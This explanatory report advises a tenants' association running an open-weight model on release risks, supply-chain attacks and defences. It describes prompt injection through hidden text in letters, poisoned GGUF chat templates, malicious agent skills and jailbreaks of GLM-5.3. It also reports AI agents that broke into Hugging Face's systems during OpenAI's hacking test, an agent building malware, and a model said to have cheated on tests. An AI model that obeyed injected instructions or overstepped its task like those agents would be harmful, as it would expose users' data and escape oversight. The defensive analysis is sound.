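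Comparing the altered model with o3 shows whether it reaches a level that OpenAI considers dangerous, and comparing it with open models shows whether the release gives attackers something new. A developer needs both comparisons because a weak model can still be the best one available for download, and a dangerous one may give attackers little new if similar models are already public.

OpenAI chose the scale, ran the test and had an interest in releasing the model, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The study covers only biology and hacking, so it doesn't show how useful an altered gpt-oss would be for fraud or harassment, which require much less expertise. Good scores on tasks and exercises also don't show that a person could carry out an attack with the model's help.

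"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI's team managed with the methods it tried, so a more skilled attacker might draw more dangerous capabilities out of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues point out that such tests have no standard procedure and that their results can depend heavily on the settings. Most research on tampering has focused on further training, but other changes, such as merging two models, can also weaken safeguards.

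### Why one test isn't enough

The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since August 2025, but better training methods, more training examples and better software for connecting a model to tools now let people do more with them. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of extra training and longer reasoning have raised some models' abilities well above what their developers advertised.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 in about two months. Anyone who assessed GLM-5.2 in June without training it further would have underestimated what its base model could become. Most attackers have far less skill and computing power than Z.ai, so they couldn't match that improvement soon. But methods that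 only a large company can use one year are often cheap and well documented a few years later.

The models used for comparison also go out of date, which can make an old release look less worrying. People can now download GLM-5.3, a more capable open-weight model than gpt-oss, so gpt-oss adds less to what they could do without it than it did in 2025, even if they can now get more out of it.

A developer could repeat its worst-case test every year, but it could not recall the weights if the model later failed. It should therefore release weights only if the altered model falls well short of the danger level, to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

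### Z.ai's two-week delay

Staged release means giving a few people access to a model before publishing its weights. The developer can then learn how people use or attack the model while it can still change its plans. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular model families from 2025 and found no mention of staged release. The documentation for one of the ten, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for.

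A year later, the company was more cautious. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. Subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, so the delay mainly affected people who wanted to run or alter it themselves. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

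The same article lists three protections that Z.ai added: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights.

Z.ai published the weights on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes a Z.ai manager who describes the two weeks as an additional, comprehensive safety evaluation. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This could influence a few very large cloud companies, but it doesn't affect the tenants' association or a criminal with a rented server.

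Outsiders can't tell whether the partners found anything during the delay or whether Z.ai changed the model in response, because the model card gives many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on September 17, almost three weeks after the weights came out. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result suggests that two weeks of testing didn't produce strong refusals.

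A delay can still help defenders if they use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs at the time of the announcement. But maintainers have to check each report, write a fix and persuade users to install it, which can easily take longer than two weeks. Anthropic moved more slowly with Claude Mythos Preview, giving trusted defenders access while keeping the weights private. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

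Staged release also ends once the weights are public. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would then have no control over how people modified or used the model. The model's page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 quantized versions.

Some developers are trying to leave capabilities out of the public version. MiniMax, another Chinese company, restricted some abilities in the general release of its M4 model and plans to offer them separately to a limited group of research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). People will probably restore those abilities if M4 merely refuses to use them, but the restriction could last much longer if M4 never learned them.

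### What an application builder can ask a developer

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Most are problems for developers and researchers, such as designing safeguards that survive tampering, or keeping part of a model on the developer's server during a staged release. Six directly affect groups like the tenants' association.

| Open problem | Why it matters to the association | What to ask the developer |
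|---|---|---|
| Filtering works for some harms and not others | "We filtered the data" doesn't show which dangers the model knows about | What did you remove, how much, and how did you test the effect? |
| Filtering in many languages | Members write in several languages | Which languages did the filter cover? |
| Harmful information in the prompt | The assistant adds retrieved text to every question | Did you test the safeguards with documents and search tools connected? |
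| Choosing which changes to test | Volunteers compress the model and might fine-tune it | Do the refusals survive 4-bit compression and harmless fine-tuning? |
| Testing thousands of models | Nobody may have tested a stranger's copy | Do you publish a compressed version that you have tested yourselves? |
| Tracing a model's ancestry | A repackaged file may not be what its label claims | Do you sign your files, or have another way to identify altered copies? |

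Tracing a model's origin is difficult even for specialists. Developers can build a watermark into a model, but fine-tuning or compression may make it undetectable. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one comes from the other. Doing this across all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on models made by merging several others.

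The association shouldn't expect full answers. Six of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined had some documentation on removing unsafe data, but for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 it was no more than three sentences long. None of the ten had documentation on training the model to resist tampering or on ways to trace altered copies. The questions are still worth sending, perhaps through the model's public discussion page, where other groups can read the reply.

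Outsiders can at least search much of Apertus's training data for dangerous documents. For a housing assistant, it is more useful to know whether the model still refuses the same requests after compression, which such a search would not show.

The volunteers can test this themselves by writing 50 requests that the assistant should decline, such as help with forging a lease or threatening a neighbour, and running them on the original Apertus and on the 4-bit copy with the guard model switched off. If the copy agrees to noticeably more of them, the volunteers should try another compression method or a less compressed copy. They should repeat the test after any fine-tuning, even on harmless material such as housing law.

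## How can the application be turned against its own users?

Testing whether Apertus still refuses members' harmful requests doesn't protect members from an outsider who tampers with the assistant. The model goes from its developer to a model hub, often through a stranger who repackages it, and then into a serving program built from other people's code. That program runs on an internet-connected server and reads documents that anyone may have written. Casper and colleagues point out that more people handle open-weight models than closed ones. This makes it easier for one person to add something harmful, such as a backdoor, and harder to trace who did it.

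### Fake uploads

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and publish files under a familiar name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found widespread impersonation there in October 2026. A fake copy of Alibaba's Qwen2 mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and one of the most popular fakes contained no model.

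A month later, the software company JFrog found a program for stealing passwords and keys disguised as a version of Llama 3.2. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys online. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. But Hugging Face had shown no warning for a second fake model from the same account, even though the model had no weights.

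The fake Llama exploited a legitimate feature. A model with an unusual design can come with its own Python code, which the loading software runs only if the user has switched on a setting that trusts remote code. The code runs before the software reads any weights, so by the time a user can test whether the model answers sensibly, it has already run. The volunteers should leave the setting off unless a model needs it, in which case one of them has to read the code first.

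### Which files can run code

Even without extra Python files, some model formats can run code when a program opens them.

| Format | Can a file run code by design? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older PyTorch files, based on Python's "pickle" format | Yes, because the file can contain instructions as well as numbers | Recent PyTorch versions block most such instructions by default, but users can turn the block off |
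| Safetensors | No, it holds only numbers and a description of them | Other files on the same download page may be harmful |
| GGUF, common for compressed models | No | It carries a chat template, and programs ignore anything added after the weights |

The association needs an up-to-date loading program as well as a safe format, because the loader can have serious bugs of its own. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera warned of a flaw in Ollama's GGUF loader. A GGUF file that misstated its own size could make the program read past the end of the file's data into other parts of the server's memory, which might well hold other people's messages. The attacker didn't need to log in, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026)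 describes a flaw in Hugging Face's own software that let malicious models run code.

### Hidden instructions in GGUF files

The chat template is a short program that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the text the model reads. Anyone who edits the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). People had downloaded them 2,428 times, but there may be fewer victims because one person can download a file several times.

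In three of the models, the template was meant to make AI agents download and run a script. In the other two, a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer was hidden after the weights, where serving software doesn't read. The program went unused for days, and anyone who tested the original upload would have found an ordinary chatbot. The uploader then changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program.

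Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but Düzgün searched only for particular tricks in one format. At least four of the five were advertised as versions without refusals, so a group that downloads Apertus from its developers wouldn't have come across them. Düzgün also publishes a tool for finding such files, and so has some interest in the threat looking serious.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a file with the same hash as one of them still available in Ollama's separate library, where it had 173 downloads.

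A poisoned template would undermine the association's main form of auditing, because members could read the published system prompt and still not know everything the model was told. A GGUF file contains its template, so the hash in the audit record covers both the weights and the template. With safetensors, the template is usually a separate file, and the volunteers need to record its hash too. They should also publish the full text that reaches the model for a few of the lawyer's 200 test questions, so that members can see any added instruction.

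### Software packages

Installing a serving program such as vLLM also installs dozens of packages that other people maintain. If an attacker takes over one maintainer's account or publishing system, the next update can run the attacker's code on every computer that installs it. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, so users got the miner even though they had downloaded the correct package from its official source.

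The volunteers can reduce this risk by listing the exact version and hash of every package and changing the list only on purpose. If they wait a week before installing routine updates, other people will often have found a poisoned release by then. They shouldn't wait to fix a flaw like the one in Ollama's loader, so whoever follows the announcements has to tell urgent security fixes from routine updates.

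Using fewer components also helps. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to different models. Attackers exploited exposed gateways, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway often stores the keys to every service behind it. The association doesn't need a gateway because it runs only one main model and a guard model on one machine.

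### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and its interface doesn't require a login. Anyone who finds such a server can list, use or copy its models, or add new ones.

The newest count comes from the security company Rapid7, which scanned the internet on November 10, 2026, and found 7,675 open Ollama servers, including 1,306 in Germany, the most of any country (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Rapid7 then read each server's list of models, which includes any that strangers have added. It found signs of strangers on 4,209 servers (54.8%). Some lists included odd marker names, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare numerical internet address. The lists don't show what else the visitors did, and someone who only used an existing model would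 leave no entry.

Other counts are much higher, mostly because they measure something else. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Cyera estimates that the flaw it reported could affect more than 300,000 servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026, only 2% of which had a basic login.

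These figures can't be compared to show a trend, and even repeating the same search can mislead. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reran a query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The query had found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and found more than 25,000 in April 2026, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them. Exposure does seem to be growing, though. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys measured a 63% rise in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months.

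SentinelOne found that more than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and considers this the most serious risk because a stranger might be able to run code or reach other systems through the model. That figure probably overstates the danger, since Ollama reports whether a model supports tools even if nobody has connected any. But 22% of hosts could also read images, which gives attackers another way to send a model hidden instructions.

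Attackers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that looked like badly configured model servers, some of them imitating vLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 requests per server per day, compared with the roughly 17 questions a day that the association's members ask. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, such as which models were installed, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to write anything. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

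An open model server would also let people bypass most of the controls the volunteers have rebuilt for the housing assistant. The login codes, the limit of 30 questions a day and the guard model are part of the web application in front of Apertus, so they don't apply to someone who can reach Apertus directly.

### Hostile text in documents

Suppose a member uploads a letter from her landlord and asks what it means. The letter includes a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to say the tenant has no legal defence. She can't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text and gives it to Apertus.

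An application can be turned against its users through prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or image that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's question and that content as one sequence of tokens. The application can label the content as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, some tailored injections worked where public ones had failed, so passing a test with known attacks is only modest reassurance.

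How much harm an injection can do depends mostly on what the application lets the model do. If Apertus can only write text, the worst outcome is a wrong answer, which is still serious for a tenant with a court date. The danger is much greater if the assistant can read private records, take in text from strangers and send information out. Software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. With all three, an instruction in one letter could make the assistant look up another member's dispute and email it to the landlord.

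An application can leak private information even if it has no email tool. If its web page automatically loads images from any address, an injected instruction can make the model put private text into the address of an image on an attacker's site. The member's browser then sends that text to the site's owner when it loads the image. The volunteers should make the page show answers as plain text, with links only to the association's own documents.

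They also need to control what goes into the document store. A letter that a member uploads should stay in that member's conversation and never be used to answer other people's questions. Only named editors should add leaflets and statutes, after converting them to plain text and reading the result. This takes more time than collecting web pages automatically, but a tenants' association doesn't need many documents.

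Guard models can look for suspicious instructions in uploads, but ordinary code gives stronger protection. If the booking tool can only propose an appointment, and someone at the advice desk has to confirm it, a malicious letter can do little more than waste time.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a community project, combines all the risks of prompt injection. Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published the free, open-source agent in November 2025, and by March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub. People run it on their own computers, connect it to a model such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT, and give it orders through messaging services such as Signal or Telegram. To be useful, it needs broad access to its user's email, calendar and other accounts.

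Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", folders of instructions for doing a particular job. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data to an outsider and injected instructions without the user noticing. They also criticised the skills repository for not vetting submissions well enough. A skill consists largely of ordinary sentences, so a scanner that looks only for harmful code could easily miss a malicious one.

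One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that for anyone who can't use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Problems have also occurred without an attacker. A student who had told his agent to explore services for AI agents found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches.

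Version 2.0 came out in August 2026 and made installation easier. The technology news site The Register found that it still stored passwords and keys unencrypted, and that the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, was off by default. Shared sessions also had no network or file-system security boundaries.

People know about these weaknesses because OpenClaw's code is public and outsiders have examined it closely, but that scrutiny didn't make the default settings safe. Running the agent locally doesn't help much either, because its power comes from the accounts its user connects. The housing assistant should instead have its own narrow tools and no access to any member's or volunteer's accounts.

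### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how intruders broke into the company's own systems in July 2026. They uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process datasets, then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack, and Hugging Face didn't know at first whose they were. OpenAI later reported that its models had done it during a test of their hacking abilities.

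In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, clusters, some source code repositories and five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmarks.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published packages and container images were clean. These findings are reassuring, but they are the company's account of its own systems. Dubach also notes that finding no unauthorised change in released software doesn't prove that the agents lacked the access to make one.

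Because so many groups download models from Hugging Face, an altered copy of a popular one could have reached thousands of people before anyone noticed. Someone who recorded a model's hash before July 9 can compare it with the current file's hash to see whether the file has changed, without trusting Hugging Face. A group that first downloaded the model later needs the developer's signature or a hash from someone else.

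Hosts also tend to run the same few models, which concentrates the risk further. SentinelOne found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common model families by every count it used, and that 48% of hosts used the same 4-bit format. A flaw in how software handles that format could affect a large share of these hosts at once, even though no single company runs them.

The hub may also change under its new owner. Huang puts the price of Nvidia's purchase at about $12.93 billion. He promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Volunteers can't enforce that promise, but their backups of the model and the serving software would let them carry on without the site.

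### What local hosting improves

The main gain from running a model locally is privacy. Members' questions don't have to go to a provider, where a break-in could expose them. The association can also check this itself, which is hard with a hosted service. Once Apertus is on the server, it needs no internet connection to answer questions, so the volunteers can block all outgoing connections from the model server and see that the assistant still works.

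Blocking outgoing connections also limits the damage from many of the attacks above, because a program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere. The block should include Hugging Face, which many AI servers are allowed to contact, because the fake Llama that JFrog found sent its stolen data there.

Hugging Face benefited from local hosting when it investigated an attack on its own systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The attackers' data, including the credentials in it, stayed within the company. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

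But local hosting moves the security work to the people who run the server. A hosted provider has staff on call, while the association relies on volunteers, and one wrong setting can let strangers read every member's questions. The association also rents its machine from a cloud company, which has physical control of it. Using a computer in its own office would end that company's control, but the volunteers would then have to encrypt the disk and worry about burglars.

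### The defences worth maintaining

After the break-in, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended familiar measures, such as isolating anything that runs code, giving each program as little access as possible, and using credentials that expire quickly. A small association can adopt a version of these measures.

| Defence | What it prevents or limits | Who maintains it |
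|---|---|---|
| Let only the web application face the internet; the model server answers only requests from the same machine | Strangers using Apertus directly and skipping the login codes and guard model | Server volunteer, who tests it from an outside connection every month and after each change |
| Block the model server's outgoing connections | Stolen data leaving the machine | Server volunteer, who opens them only for updates |
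| Download safetensors files from the developer, make the 4-bit copy in-house and leave remote code off | Fake uploads and tampered GGUF files | Model volunteer, at each new release |
| Fix package versions, and run the model in an isolated account without access to logs or keys | Poisoned updates, and the damage from any that get through | Two code volunteers, who check security announcements weekly |
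| Keep tools narrow and have a person confirm anything that leaves the system | Harm from hostile text in documents | Code volunteers review each tool; the advice desk confirms bookings |

The association should start with the network settings in the first two rows. They take perhaps an afternoon to set up, cost nothing, and work even if the volunteers later make a mistake about a file or package.

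Keeping these defences going for years is harder. At least two people need access to the server, or a fix will have to wait until one person is back from holiday. They should use separate accounts with two-step login, including on GitHub, because anyone who takes over the project's page could send a harmful update to every group that copied the assistant. When a volunteer leaves, somebody has to cancel their access the same day.

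If nobody will promise to do the weekly check, the association could pay a local company to maintain the server, or have a provider run Apertus. Another organisation could then access members' questions, but that is safer than a server nobody updates.

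## How much risk do open models and the applications built on them add?

The association's defences protect its own members, but a sceptical neighbour might worry that volunteers who publish an assistant built on a downloadable model are also helping criminals. Somebody could certainly misuse the assistant, as people misuse word processors, so the risk should be judged by how much harm is added by making the model and the code public.

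### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to work this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

People already have closed models, search engines, older open models and ordinary software, so expected harm without the release is never zero. Both attackers and defenders get the new model, so expected harm with the release depends on how much it helps each. If it helps defenders more, the marginal risk is negative.

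The framework has six steps. Suppose the neighbour fears that a landlord will copy the housing assistant to write letters that frighten tenants into leaving:

1. Describe the threat. The landlord uses the copy to write false legal threats.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens anyway. Landlords sent such letters long before language models existed.
3. List the existing defences. Tenants can take a letter to the advice desk, and a court has to approve an eviction.
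4. Look for evidence that the release makes things worse. The landlord could already download Apertus, ask a hosted chatbot for a stern letter or copy a template.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added harm. The association could publish a leaflet on recognising false threats.
6. State the assumptions. One is that few landlords would bother to install the software.

By this reasoning, the assistant's code adds almost nothing to the threat. For many kinds of more serious misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers hadn't gathered enough evidence to estimate the marginal risk of open models.

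One weakness of the method is that the baseline keeps moving. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a regulator judging releases one at a time might approve them all and end up with a total risk it would have rejected in a single step. This is a good reason to also compare a model with a fixed danger level, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### How far open models trail closed ones

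The most detailed recent evidence is about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long open models take to match closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

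The other kind was a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to break into without help. The main range has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

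CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. The British and American institutes reached this result separately, so it is probably about right for June 2026.

AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than their scores suggest. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again.

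Price is not much of an obstacle either. One full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Open models that trail closed ones by only a few months can still be much less capable if closed models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in ability AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match them. The gap matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, people who maintain software have perhaps half a year to fix such flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no filters.

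### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, after its two-week delay. A month later, Anthropic reported that the model had built working exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. That difference is within the margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better at building exploits.

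Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, which are often cheaper. Supporters of open models can have commercial interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an advocate of more American open models. Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on.

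Testers that don't sell models also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security research company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Z.ai's own scores come from a news report by Baptista and Chen.

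| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Building exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Z.ai | Finding flaws and confirming them (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Z.ai | The same tasks, in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
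| Irregular | Attacks with several dependent stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

These results are consistent with each other. GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, but well behind the newer Mythos 5 at building attacks. Mythos 5 finished 1.7 times as many tasks as GLM-5.3 in two hours and 1.9 times as many in six, so it also gained more from the extra time. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 trails the leading models.

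GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks and completed three. In those three, it took over one application, used it to reach internal services, and coordinated its work across several machines. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By that rough measure, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind closed models.

In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's training data included many such programs, and memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare with, so the test may overstate how useful the model would be. Closed models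 also use memorized code, so the problem affects the scores more than the ranking.

To judge marginal risk, it is more useful to compare GLM-5.3 with the models attackers could already download than with Mythos Preview. One of the strongest of these was Kimi K3, which CAISI found more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The two testers may have used different settings, but the 22-point gap, together with the Japanese result, suggests that the release of GLM-5.3 gave attackers a substantially better tool.

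GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, so an attacker could run a private copy on four rented processors with 80 gigabytes each. At the $2.40 per processor-hour that Public AI planned for, this would cost less than $10 an hour. Most criminal groups could afford that, but they would need someone who could set up the server.

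### Applications that use models without refusals

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), examines what people build, which capability tests don't show. The company found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, because people could use those for legitimate or harmful purposes.

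The researchers searched GitHub for 59 terms based on the names of models without refusals and 37 terms that describe applications. They also checked 21 topic tags and the accounts of people known to work with these models, and ran extra searches in Chinese and Japanese. This produced 44,705 candidates, which they classified and filtered to keep only applications that included such a model, recommended one or used one by default.

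Many of these applications sound ordinary. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16%, and document-processing programs another 16%. A security tool could belong to a criminal or to someone a company hired to test its defences. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

The labels are rough. A language model assigned them in a single pass, and 10a Labs didn't check them against human judgements or measure how often they were wrong. "Explicitly malicious" covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include some adult fiction. Harmless applications had no separate category.

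Even a fairly good classifier could distort the result. If it correctly labels a share r of the malicious applications and wrongly labels a share f of the others as malicious, then

true malicious share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

If the classifier caught 90% of malicious applications and wrongly labelled 10% of benign ones as malicious, the true share of malicious applications would be 19% rather than 25%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly labelled 20% of benign ones, the true share would be only 7%. But if it caught 60% of malicious applications and wrongly labelled no benign ones, the true share would be 42%.

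The 25% would not apply to community applications in general even if the classifier were perfect, because the researchers looked only for projects that use models without refusals. The housing assistant runs an unmodified Apertus, so it could not have been in the sample. Jewitt and colleagues confirmed 167,959 applications on GitHub that load a model from Hugging Face, and 411 would be about 0.2% of that number. That isn't a real rate either, because the two studies searched differently and many of the applications in the 10a Labs study get their models elsewhere. But the comparison shows how much the percentage depends on which applications the researchers count.

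The study could also miss a lot of misuse because it covered only public projects, and a fraudster has little reason to publish code. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each, which suggests that most have a small audience, but a tool that only one criminal uses can still do serious harm.

The timing may be the most useful evidence for judging marginal risk. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, after the models had become easier to install but months before the number of models without refusals surged. 10a Labs therefore concludes that ease of use matters more than the number of models available. About 110 of the applications mention a messaging service, through which people can use a model without installing anything.

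An application can add risk of its own if it gives people without technical skills a model that will help with anything. A community group adds much less risk when it builds a narrow application on an unmodified model, because anyone who wants to misuse that model could download it directly.

### Why there are few confirmed attacks

On October 6, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote in "The cyber risk discourse is broken" that he saw little public evidence of serious attacks using the model. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on Ai2's Olmo models, argued that one might expect to hear about such attacks if GLM-5.3 gave attackers a much better tool. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks the scarcity of such evidence weakens the case for banning open models.

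In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects in April, Lambert considered an open model at Mythos's level a more serious concern than the threats predicted around GPT-4, which were more hypothetical. He also argued that open models keep up with closed ones better on benchmarks than in varied practical work. If so, GLM-5.3 may be less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest.

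Later in October, so many critical software flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He saw reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix the problems.

A rise in reported flaws is hard to interpret because defenders report the flaws they find, while criminals usually keep theirs secret. The trusted defenders who used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, so part of the rise could be a benefit of AI, provided that people install the fixes.

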